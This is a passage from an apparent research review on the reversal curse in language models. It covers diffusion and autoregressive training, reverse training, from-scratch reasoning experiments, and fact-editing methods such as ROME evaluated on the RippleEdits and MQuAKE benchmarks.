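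Jeon and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. In the training example, B is to the right of the blank, but in the reverse question, "B is ___", it is to the left. A model could in principle learn separate predictions for each arrangement, so training on one need not help with the other.

Their analysis of a one-layer model identifies what the two tasks share. When B is visible and the model has to fill a blank, B contributes the following amount to the score of A:

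contribution = α × Y(A, B)

The stored weight Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A, and the attention weight α determines how much the model draws on the word at B's position. Many current models encode word positions in a way that affects α but not Y, so training on "___ is B" raises the same Y(A, B) that the question "B is ___" uses. Jeon and colleagues prove that a small training step on the forward sentence also lowers the loss on the reverse one, considering only the step's effect on these stored weights. They also show that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together, under a statistical assumption they call an idealisation.

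In tests with sequences of 10 to 40 tokens, a one-layer diffusion model trained in one order scored between 34% and 56% in the reverse order. A one-layer autoregressive model scored 0% in reverse, though both models scored above 96% in the trained order. The diffusion model's reverse accuracy also depended on how it encoded positions. At a length of 10 tokens, it scored 11.5% when position affected the stored evidence as well as attention, 43.1% with rotary encoding, the usual method in current language models, and 99.8% with a method that only adds a number to each attention score. These differences are good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since the data and the objective stayed the same.

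The effect also appears in full-size models. Two diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on facts about parents and children in one direction, scored between 43.7% and 54.0% when tested in the opposite direction, far above the autoregressive models in the same test.

In the analysis, a diffusion model has separate weights for the two directions of a fact. Y(A, B) supports A when B is visible, and Y(B, A) supports B when A is visible. Training updates both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, so the analysis does not imply that the model stores one fact and reads it in both directions. Jeon and colleagues also state that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns which relation is the inverse of which, or how it avoids reversing statements that it should not reverse.

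### One concept in two roles

In the toy matrix, B as an input corresponds to a column and B as an output to a row, and no mechanism ties them together. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that something similar happens in large networks. A model represents Tom Smith in its lower layers when it reads his name as the subject of a sentence, and in its upper layers when it is about to produce his name as an answer. Wang and Sun conjecture that the model fails to bind these as representations of the same person, which would leave facts about Smith as subject unconnected to facts about him as object.

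Researchers tested whether transformers can learn reversal at all by removing names from the problem. They represented each person as a single trainable vector and had the model predict one person from another person and a relation. The model trained on many facts in both directions, and on facts about other people in one direction only. Standard transformers reversed these one-way facts well. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. When the researchers gave each person a two-token name and trained ordinary models to predict the names, accuracy on reverse questions was 0.0%.

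This result limits what we can conclude from the argument about gradients, because the models that represented each entity as a single vector learned the missing reversals even though their standard next-item loss did not directly train them. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer transformer failed, although its entities were also single tokens. But its training data included 140 pairs in both orders, whereas Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities for the two-way facts and trained for up to 3 million steps. The experiments also differ in other ways, and neither paper isolates the difference that explains the outcomes.

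Wang and Sun think a second problem, which they call entanglement, makes binding harder. A network builds its representation of a person from the name, and similar names activate overlapping sets of internal units. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and let α and β be the unit activations that produce them. After a training step of size η on a loss L, a changes by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

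The ∂L/∂a term is the change to a that would reduce the loss. The other term comes from b, and its size depends on the overlap α·β. Learning about one person therefore disturbs the model's representation of anyone with a similar name.

To see whether binding would help, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts an internal representation of the next person instead of the person's name. Training encouraged the model to represent a person the same way whether it was reading about them or predicting them. It could reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers or made more people share parts of their names. Adding a memory layer, which keeps the representations of different names apart, improved the results considerably. The memory layer did not help a transformer that predicted names in the ordinary way.

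These experiments support the binding hypothesis but do not confirm it. Wang and Sun find that models designed to have consistent representations do better, and infer that ordinary models lack them. They do not measure the inconsistency in a pretrained language model. Their design also relies on knowing in advance where the network represents each person, and on every name belonging to exactly one person. They acknowledge that this requires a lot of human scaffolding.

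Wang and Sun also tried to show what a model could do with reversible facts. Suppose a model has stored that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y is Z. It can add the values to learn that 8 is Z, but it needs to store that Z is 8 before it can use Z in another sum. On problems with roughly 400 to 6,500 such facts and an answer three steps from the known values, their model outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts. They trained their model specifically for such problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about general reasoning ability. Still, it is an example of a network working out consequences as it stores new information, which high inferential integration would require.

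### Training on reversed text

The most direct repair is to train the model on the missing direction too. A text's probability is a product of predictions made either from left to right or from right to left. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They compared four ways of reversing it: token by token, word by word, word by word with names kept whole, and in segments of random length that keep their internal order. With names kept whole, a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth to Mary Lee Pfeiffer begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise".

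On an artificial task with invented names, a model trained the standard way scored 0% on held-out reversals. Reversing the training text word by word raised accuracy to 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five, probably because the model had learned the names backwards. When the reversal kept each name in its original word order, accuracy was 100% at every name length.

Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on invented celebrities like those in Berglund and colleagues' experiment. Reversing the order of random segments raised its accuracy on reversed name-first facts from 0% to 99%, and on reversed description-first facts from 4% to 70%. Reversing all the words except those within names also worked for name-first facts, but left accuracy on description-first facts at 6%, because the answers to those questions are descriptions, and their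 words appeared in reverse order in the reversed text. The model could produce an answer in the new direction only if training had shown that answer in normal word order.

Reverse training can teach a model to name a person from several attributes together but not from the birth date alone. One test used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name and giving six attributes, such as the birth date. After reverse training with names kept whole, the model produced the right name 99.0% of the time when given all six attributes, 87.8% when given three, and 0.0% when given only the birth date. Some of these people may share a birth date, but that would not reduce the score to zero. The model failed even though it had seen the birth date and the name together in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes after all the attributes in the reversed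 text, so the model learns to predict it from them jointly.

Reverse training during pretraining had a smaller effect. A reverse-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters could name a celebrity from a parent's name within ten attempts on 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. The best reverse-trained model scored slightly lower on standard benchmarks of general ability, averaging 48.8% against 49.4% for the ordinary model, which was trained on twice as much original text.

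### One fact or two

Wang and Sun object that repairs of this kind sidestep the problem, because the model still does not store the two directions as one piece of information. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno and his colleagues examine this issue by comparing two masking objectives with ordinary next-token training. The first is masked language modelling, in which the model predicts missing words from the words on both sides. The second keeps an autoregressive model and places a copy of the sentence, with some words hidden, before the complete sentence. The model still predicts from left to right, but it sometimes has to produce A after seeing "___ is B".

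Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, but the tests used facts that had appeared in only one. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions that the models answered correctly on three datasets. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. The "source" is the entity that comes first in the forward sentence, so it is the answer to the reverse question.

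| Dataset | Masked language model | Autoregressive model with masking | Source never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

For the last column, the researchers never hid the source during training. The models still filled in other blanks, and the masked language model still saw the words on both sides of them, but reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. Seeing words on both sides is therefore not enough for a model to recall facts in reverse. With the abstract symbols, the researchers also varied which parts of the sentence they hid. The autoregressive model had some success in every setup where they sometimes hid the source. The masked language model succeeded reliably only when they hid the source and the target, the entity that comes second.

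In another test, the researchers trained a masked language model on forward sentences and never hid the target. The model always saw the target and needed it to predict the source. When they then asked for the target, accuracy was 0%, even though the test kept the trained order. This suggests that the reversal curse depends less on word order than on which words a model learns to produce. Ordinary next-token training links the two, because a model that reads "A is B" never has to produce A after seeing B.

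In the identity bridge method, the model has to produce the source from phrases such as "the wife of Alice's husband", never from the target's name. Ma and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that the source must be a prediction target somewhere in training, but it counts against the stronger claim that the model must be trained to predict the source from the target.

A model that had learned only that A and B go together might name A whenever it saw B. To test for this, Coda-Forno and his colleagues trained models on "femp are more dangerous than glon", then asked what glon are more dangerous than. The models never answered "femp", so they had learned something about the relation as well as the pairing. The researchers concede that one could call this behaviour successful generalisation, and they treat separate storage as a question about implementation.

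To study storage, they recorded the network's activity just before it gave an answer. If a fact and its reverse shared a representation, the activity for both should be similar. Averaged over 20 facts, the activity for a fact was far from that for its reverse under both methods. In the masked language model, the reverse looked much like an unrelated fact.

Two distant representations could still have a regular connection, such as a fixed shift that turns any fact into its reverse. To test for this, the researchers subtracted the activity for each reverse fact from that for the forward one and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For the autoregressive model with masking, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked language model, it mainly confused reversals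 with pairs of facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries and that neither has a general operation for reversing a fact.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A linear probe can only detect linear patterns, and the researchers say that a nonlinear mapping between the directions remains possible. The distances come from only 20 facts. The models were small, with 340 million and 4 billion parameters for the language datasets. The two training methods used different models on those datasets, which makes the methods hard to compare. The distances and the probes also give conflicting results about which method groups facts more strongly by their source.

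Another problem is that the measurements were taken just before the answer, when the network is about to produce B in one case and A in the other. Its activity might differ for that reason alone, even if both answers drew on one stored fact. The experiments that never hid the source are stronger evidence, because they changed the training and measured the effect on answers. They show that each direction needs its own kind of training, which is consistent with separate storage but could also happen without it. A more direct test would change what a repaired model stores in one direction and check whether its answers in the other direction also change.

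## Models trained from scratch: missing rule or missing access

Suppose a model has learned that A is the father of a boy, B, but cannot say whose son B is. It may lack the inference rule that leads from "father" to "son". Or it may have the rule but be unable to retrieve the fact, because the question starts from B and training linked the fact to A. A missing rule looks more like a gap in the model's understanding of "father" than a retrieval failure does.

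Ma and colleagues note that much earlier research points to the first explanation, that models memorise facts without learning general rules. The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* defends the second. Its author observes that GPT-3.5 can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son once the prompt says that she is Tom Cruise's mother. On this view, the model can reason about the relation, but Pfeiffer's name is so rare in training text that it retrieves little information by itself.

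Training a model from scratch can separate these explanations. Researchers start with random weights and generate all of the training text with a program. They can include both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A" for thousands of families, so that the model can learn the rule. For other families, they can leave out the second sentence. They can then ask some questions that need the rule and others that need only the fact.

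### Inverse questions about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used this method early on in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, in the name-first format that Golovneva and colleagues later used to test reverse training. They trained models on all the biographies and on inverse questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a certain date in Princeton. They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

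Accuracy was close to zero, even when a question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Rewording the biographies, shuffling their sentences, using larger models and making the population 50 times as large made no real difference. The models improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the name.

The models had seen answers to inverse questions about up to 50,000 people, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the failure. But every inverse question required going from attributes to a name, so the experiment can't distinguish a missing rule from missing access.

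Other results in the paper show that a model can have a fact and still fail to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model that could learn to give birth dates almost perfectly to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After training on examples about 10,000 people, it answered correctly for 75.9% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also trained it to write down the month before answering, its accuracy rose to 94.2%. Sorting twelve months into odd and even is easy, so the difficulty seems to be in applying the rule to a fact the model has not written down.

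GPT-4 could sometimes recall a fact indirectly. It produced the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. With Bible verses, however, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the number of the given verse, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the many online texts that print verse numbers both before and after the verses.

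### Varying the rule and the order separately

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, by Yihua Zhu, Qianying Liu and colleagues, describes a more discriminating test. (Yihua Zhu is not the Zhu who led the 2024 work on training dynamics.) A program generates small sets of facts, called graphs, about three people and their jobs. One pair of people has an inverse relation, such as father and son, and another has a symmetric one, such as friendship. In these graphs a father's child is always a son, so the rule has no exceptions.

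The training graphs include both relations in both directions. Another 500 graphs, used for evaluation and about other people, include each relation in only one direction. The program generates several paragraphs about each graph, choosing each sentence's wording from four templates and shuffling the sentences. The model trains on the paragraphs from both kinds of graph, then on questions and answers about the training graphs only.

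If an evaluation graph contains "A is the father of B", the researchers can ask about it in four ways:

| | Trained order: the question gives A, the answer is B | Reversed order: the question gives B, the answer is A |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation word | A is the father of who? | Who is the father of B? |
| Inverse relation word | Who is the son of A? | B is the son of who? |

To answer "Who is the son of A?", the model can start from A and recall B, as it did in training. The question still appears to require the inverse rule, because the training data never states that B is the son of A. "Who is the father of B?" requires no rule, because the training data states that fact in the same terms, but the model has to start from B and recall A.

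A model without the rule should therefore do worse on "Who is the son of A?" than on "Who is the father of B?" The opposite should hold for a model with an order bias, whose recall depends on whether the question presents the two people in the trained order.

The results fit order bias. A 12-layer model trained on 2,000 graphs, with ten paragraphs about each, correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?" but at best about 50% of questions like "Who is the father of B?". Yihua Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy was far lower in the reversed order for both stated and implied facts.

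Symmetric relations showed the same pattern. "Friend" is its own inverse, so a model whose only problem was the link between "father" and "son" should have done better on reversed questions about friends. Accuracy was about equally low for both kinds of relation.

A score of 50% is still much higher than the near-zero scores in most reversal experiments, which may be partly due to the order of the sentences. Every person also has a job sentence, and the program shuffles the sentences, so B's name often comes earlier in the paragraph than "A is the father of B". The model then has to predict A after reading B, which gives it some training in the reverse direction. The small size of the graphs may also raise the score. Each has only three people, so a model that had learned only which names go together could guess between the other two and be right half the time. The paper does not test whether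 the model is guessing this way, but if it is, its ability to retrieve a particular relation in reverse is even weaker than the score suggests.

### Job facts and a diffusion model

The job sentences came in both orders, such as "chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef", unlike the sentences about relatives and friends. Scores on the forward and reverse questions about jobs were almost identical. Yihua Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on both orders largely removes the gap between forward and reverse scores.

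Their job questions do not really test this. The forward version is "A's job is what?" and the reverse version is "What is the job of A?", so both give the person and ask for the job. Neither requires the model to name a person given their job, and such a question would have no single answer because thousands of people share 300 occupations. Other evidence, including the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote to put attributes first, better supports the claim that text in both orders helps.

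The researchers also trained a diffusion model, which learns by filling in blanks, with the same basic architecture as the autoregressive model. It recalled stated facts about people almost equally well in both orders, scoring about 4% higher on reversed questions on average. This agrees with the advantage that Jeon and colleagues found in much larger diffusion models.

The comparison is not fully controlled. In a full paragraph, the diffusion model could have filled in a missing name by copying it from the sentence that stated the reverse relation. To prevent this, the researchers added single sentences and partial paragraphs to its training text. They also call their method for fine-tuning the model on questions immature, and claim only that the gap between the two orders is small.

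The two models differ in both their training objective and how they generate text. The paper attributes the bias to left-to-right generation, but the gradient analyses identify the effect of training on the weights as the source, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

### Learning the rule while losing the facts

To test the rule without relying on stored facts, the researchers put a fact about new people in the prompt and had the models complete text such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". The models trained on 2,000 graphs scored close to 0% on these completions, although they could answer more than 95% of questions about the consequences of stored facts.

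With more training graphs, the pattern flipped. Between 5,000 and 10,000 graphs, accuracy on the completions rose from 18% to 95% for inverse relations and from 34% to 97% for symmetric ones. When the researchers posed the task as a question, accuracy improved later, after 20,000 graphs, and reached about 85%. Meanwhile, accuracy on the consequences of stored facts fell to below 5% at 200,000 graphs.

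The decline is probably due to limited memory capacity. With more graphs, a network of the same size has to store more names, and the models' recall of directly stated facts also fell towards zero. Adding layers restored much of the lost accuracy. A model trained on 200,000 graphs therefore seems to fail "Who is the son of A?" because it lacks the fact about A, not because it has lost the rule.

The same increase in data favors learning a general pattern. Yihua Zhu and colleagues suggest that with few graphs the model relies on which names occur together, but with many it develops a reusable mechanism. Varied wording also matters. With 10,000 graphs, accuracy on inverse completions rose from 13.5% with one paragraph per graph to 95% with ten. But with 2,000 graphs, accuracy was still zero at 100 paragraphs per graph, so rewording the same facts did not make up for having too few of them.

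Very small models also had one ability without the other. With enough graphs, a two-layer model completed about 85% of the prompts about new people, but it scored near 0% on the consequences of stored facts regardless of the amount of data. Applying the pattern to a sentence in the prompt evidently requires a much smaller network than storing hundreds of facts and answering questions about them.

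The models trained on 2,000 graphs may have learned a weak version of the rule, which their final layers suppressed. The researchers examined each layer's next-word probabilities as the models completed a prompt. In these models, the correct name's average probability rose to about 15% in the later layers, then fell in the last two. In models trained on 10,000 or more graphs, the correct name began to stand out around layer 5 and kept its lead.

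With 20,000 graphs, one model became almost perfect at the completions after about 20 passes through the data, and only later improved on the consequences of stored facts. The rule therefore does not have to develop from memorised examples.

The researchers found a similar threshold in GPT-2 small, an existing model that they trained further on the same kind of text. Its score on the completions began at 6% to 8%, stayed below 40% up to 30,000 graphs and reached about 99% at 50,000. They didn't test whether this model also had trouble with reversed questions.

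The models had less success with a rule that combines two facts: if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. Accuracy on new names stayed near 0% with 50,000 training graphs and rose to 47.6% with 100,000. Even 47.6% may overstate what the model learned, because if the prompt names only these three people, a model that guessed between the two not being asked about would be right about half the time.

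### Is order bias the whole explanation?

Yihua Zhu and colleagues conclude that order bias causes the reversal failures and that the models know what the relation words mean. The first half of this conclusion is well supported. A model that answers "Who is the son of A?" but not "Who is the father of B?" fails the question that needs no rule, so a missing rule cannot explain the difference.

The evidence that the models have the rule is weaker. In the evaluation graphs, only one other person ever comes after A in a sentence, so a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" by naming that person, without using the connection between "father" and "son". The near-zero scores on new names make it more plausible that the models trained on 2,000 graphs do this. A harder test would state that A is the father of B and the husband of C, then ask for both A's son and A's wife, because a model that ignored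 the relation word would confuse B and C.

The completions also allow a shortcut, because after "A is the father of B. B is the son of", the only other name available is A. The researchers acknowledge that simple matching might solve some of these prompts. They regard the results as evidence of rule-like generalisation but do not call them a definitive test of understanding. An in-prompt experiment by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues has the same weakness. They trained a separate model on sentences that state a fact and then its reversal. The model could complete new combinations, but every sentence ended with the word it began with.

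The wording of the questions may also account for some of the reversed-order gap. The fine-tuning examples printed in the paper have the form "Who is the son of A?", not "B is the son of who?", and the second form could be harder just because it is unfamiliar. This might help explain why the paper also finds a gap for facts given in the prompt, where both names appear. It can't explain the gap for stated facts, because the model still does worse on the reversed question there, even though that question has the familiar form.

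The researchers also acknowledge that their text comes from a few templates, that they study only a few relations, and that most results come from a single training run. The sharp thresholds might fall elsewhere in another run, although the difference between the two orders appears across many settings.

There is separate evidence of missing access in large released models. Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning let reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not reliably recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had shown no sign of storing. Each question was about a single fact and left little to work out, so the reasoning probably helped the models find what they had stored. That would also explain why reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions.

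Autoregressive models can avoid order bias, however. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 27 models from scratch on the relations within 1,000 invented families. For half the families, the training text left out every sentence stating who someone's father or mother was but kept those stating who someone's son or daughter was. All the models learned the training text perfectly. They differed in weight decay, a training setting that favours small weights. Models with little weight decay did badly on the missing facts. With more, some models got almost all of these facts right, while others still failed.

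This test is easier than most because everyone in a family shares a middle and last name, so a question that names a child narrows the father to three candidates. A model that ignored the child's first name would still guess right a third of the time. But guessing can't explain scores above 98%, so the successful models had inferred which parent belonged to which child.

Kim and colleagues looked for the difference inside the networks. They tried to describe each relation by a matrix M that scores a pair of people, where s and o are the network's internal vectors for the two:

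score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

Swapping the two people and flipping M across its diagonal leaves the score unchanged, since sᵀ M o = oᵀ Mᵀ s. The flipped matrix for "husband" should therefore work as the matrix for "wife". In a successful model, it was highly accurate in that role, and the matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers. In a model that failed on reversed questions, the matrices did little better than chance.

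This evidence is correlational, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain anything similar. But it suggests that choosing between a missing rule and missing access may be too simple. If a network represents "husband" and "wife" as two directions of one relation, learning a fact in one direction may also make it available in the other. A network could instead learn to turn "husband" into "wife" when both names are in the prompt, yet be unable to retrieve the first name from the second when the fact is stored in its weights.

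## Experiments that edit a fact and test its consequences

Editing experiments usually change a fact that the model already has, then test its answers about other facts that depend on it. They test inferential integration more directly than reversal experiments, which test whether the model can state a new fact in the other order. The results are easier to interpret with some knowledge of what an edit does to the weights.

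### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which several later methods build on. The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact, such as when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then kept the noise but restored the model's original internal state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered an average of 8.7 of those points.

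Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Restoring only the feed-forward output at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward parts in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and return what the model has memorised about it.

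ROME therefore treats one matrix in a middle layer as an associative memory, a much larger version of the two-word matrix that stores "A leads to B". The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the vector that comes out. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME keeps the key the same and changes the value it retrieves.

The researchers calculate the key, k\*, by running the model on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and averaging the results. They use gradient descent to find the new value, v\*, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's information about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

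The last step is to change the matrix W so that it returns v\* for k\*. If the columns of K are the keys of other stored facts and the columns of V are their values, ROME solves

minimise ‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k\* = v\*

The constraint requires the new matrix W′ to return the new value for the subject. The quantity to minimise is the total error on everything else in the memory. The solution is

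W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix currently returns Wk\* for the subject, so the edit must add v\* − Wk\*. The matrix C = KKᵀ, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions other keys tend to use. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ reduces the weight on the directions those keys use most, and dividing by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly v\* for the subject. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

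The formula also gives the effect on any other input. For another key k, the output changes by

W′k − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 when k is the edited subject's own key, and 0 when k has no overlap with that key by this measure. Suppose keys have two components, the keys for other facts are usually large in the first and small in the second, and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. If the subject's key is (1, 1), an input of (1, 0) receives about 1% of the change and an input of (0, 1) about 99%. Without C, each would receive half. Including C therefore concentrates the edit on the parts of the subject's key that other facts share least.

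Editing works very well for the edited fact itself. On a standard set of 10,000 question-answering edits, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before a ROME edit and 99.8% of the time after it.

But the calculation does not identify the consequences of the new fact. It treats all the model's other memories as things to preserve, including any that the edit has made false, so a failure to update them may reflect the method as much as the model. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the edits work in only one direction. Editing what the model recalls from the Space Needle's name does not change what it recalls when asked for a city's iconic landmark, so changing both takes two edits. Here the reversal curse follows from the formula, because the second question produces a different key.

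### Giving Prince a new sibling

Early evaluations of editing methods checked whether a model gave the new answer, whether it did so when the question was reworded, and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argue that these checks omit the facts that follow from the edit. They note that Hase and colleagues (2023) had already examined whether updates to a model's beliefs carry through to entailed facts. Their own benchmark, RippleEdits, covers a wider range of effects.

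In one of the paper's examples, a model is edited so that the singer Prince has a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what each of the benchmark's six tests requires for this edit.

| Criterion | What the model should answer after the edit | Does the edit change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes |
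| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe | Yes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before | No |

Logical generalization covers inferences that depend on what a relation means. Being a sibling is symmetric, so the first row is a reversal. In the two compositionality tests, the model has to combine the edit with another fact. In the first test, it must go from Prince to Carminowe and then to Carminowe's profession. The question in the second test doesn't name Prince, so the model must identify him as the founder of Paisley Park Records before it can use the edit.

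Cohen and colleagues generated the edits and questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using hand-written rules and sentence templates for 54 relations. The abstract reports 5,000 edits, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 4,000. Half of these are real facts that Wikidata had recently added. The rest are false statements, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each false statement replaces the true object with another of the same type, so the capital of France might become London. The three groups average between 19 and 27 test questions per edit. In a manual check of 200 questions, all made sense.

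A model can fail a question about consequences because the edit failed or because it never knew the other facts involved. The researchers therefore counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had given the right original answer before the edit. For example, they checked that a model knew the children of a person's new parent before asking it about the person's new siblings. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these filters left about 72% of the edits to random subjects and 34% of their questions. For popular subjects, they left 76% of both.

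Even after this filtering, average scores for the editing methods were only 38% to 66%. The methods tested were ROME, MEMIT (an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once) and MEND (which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes). A model passed a question if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens, so strict marking can't explain the low scores. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best overall results.

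The averages combine questions whose answers should change with questions whose answers should not, so they do not measure integration by themselves. The scores for each criterion are more informative. Scores for subject aliasing were at least 86.8% in every setting, so the edits reached other names for the same person. For ROME, this suggests that the model represents "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" with similar keys at the edited layer, although the researchers did not test this.

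Most other scores were lower and depended on the editing method. The table gives the percentages for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits.

| Editing method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

MEND did better than the other methods at logical generalization but much worse at combining facts. The same model can therefore appear more or less integrated depending on how researchers edit it and which consequences they test.

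Scores are surprisingly low on the relation specificity questions, which concern other facts about the subject, such as who Prince's mother is. GPT-2 XL answered these questions correctly before the edit but got more than 60% of them wrong after a ROME edit. So besides failing to change many facts that should have changed, the edits damaged many that should have stayed the same. This damage has little to do with whether the model can draw inferences.

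When Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, the logical generalization score was 53.8% for edits to random subjects and 5.5% for edits to popular ones. They suggest that popular subjects are harder to edit because more facts depend on them. Part of the gap may come from the filter, which removed questions that required facts GPT-J lacked. It kept 76% of the questions about popular subjects but only 34% of those about random ones, so the two scores come from rather different samples. Still, GPT-J almost never drew the logical consequences of an edit to a popular subject, even though the edit itself had worked.

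### Wrong answers and old answers

Cohen and colleagues took 200 questions that each model failed after an edit and sorted the answers by hand to see how often the model still gave its old answer. This might be expected if the edit were isolated, adding the new fact but leaving the model's other beliefs unchanged.

After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave its old answer in 27% of the failures, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) in 24%, and LLaMA in 20.5%. The models avoided answering in 31% to 45% of failures, for example by calling the answer "unknown" or "a mystery". In another 34.5% to 42%, they gave a different wrong answer or produced unrelated text.

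In most failures, therefore, the edit did have some effect. It often stopped the model from giving its old answer without leading it to the correct new one. This is still poor integration, but it is different from holding two incompatible beliefs in separate places. Evasive answers are especially hard to classify, because someone who hears that Prince has an unfamiliar brother might reasonably stop being sure about the rest of the family.

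These percentages may understate how often models keep an outdated answer. On a relation specificity question, the old answer is still correct, so a model that gives it has not failed. The researchers do not say whether they excluded these questions from the sample. Before filtering, such questions made up about 30% of those about popular subjects. If the researchers kept them, the share of old answers among questions whose answers should have changed could be noticeably higher than a quarter.

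### Questions that combine several facts

At about the same time, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues developed *MQuAKE* (2023), another benchmark, which focuses on multi-hop questions. For example, if a country gets a new head of state, the answer to "Who is married to the country's head of state?" should also change. One part of the benchmark uses invented changes, and the other uses real changes over time. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, the second part has 1,868 cases, each with a single edit and three differently worded versions of its question. Three-quarters of the cases need only two facts.

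Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J with these real changes. With every method except fine-tuning, the model almost always gave the new fact when asked directly. It could also supply the separate facts that each multi-hop question required. But it did much worse on the multi-hop questions themselves than before the edit, because it usually failed to combine those facts.

The edited models performed substantially better when prompted to write out their reasoning before answering. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to use the new fact internally, and that recalling it explicitly helps a great deal. Allen-Zhu and Li's model also did better with birth months when it wrote down the first step. Once a model has written a fact, it can use it as part of the text it is reading.

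The way ROME works suggests one reason for the difference. An edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name at the edited layer. A question about the spouse of a country's head of state contains the country's name, which triggers the edit, but not the name of the new head of state. The model therefore has to retrieve facts about a person whose name is not in the text, and it may have few layers left to do so. Written reasoning puts the name into the text, so the model can then retrieve facts about that person as usual. This explanation is based on the method's design, and the benchmark's scores alone do not establish it.

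Multi-hop performance fell further for every method Zhong and colleagues tested when they made many edits together, in batches of up to 3,000 for invented facts and 1,868 for real ones.

### Better protection for other facts

Much of the later work on editing has tried to reduce the damage to facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, adds a strict condition to the weight change. It collects the keys of facts to preserve, and restricts the change to directions in which it has no effect on them. If K₀ contains those keys and Δ is the change, then

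ΔK₀ = 0

so the edited layer returns the same values for these keys as before.

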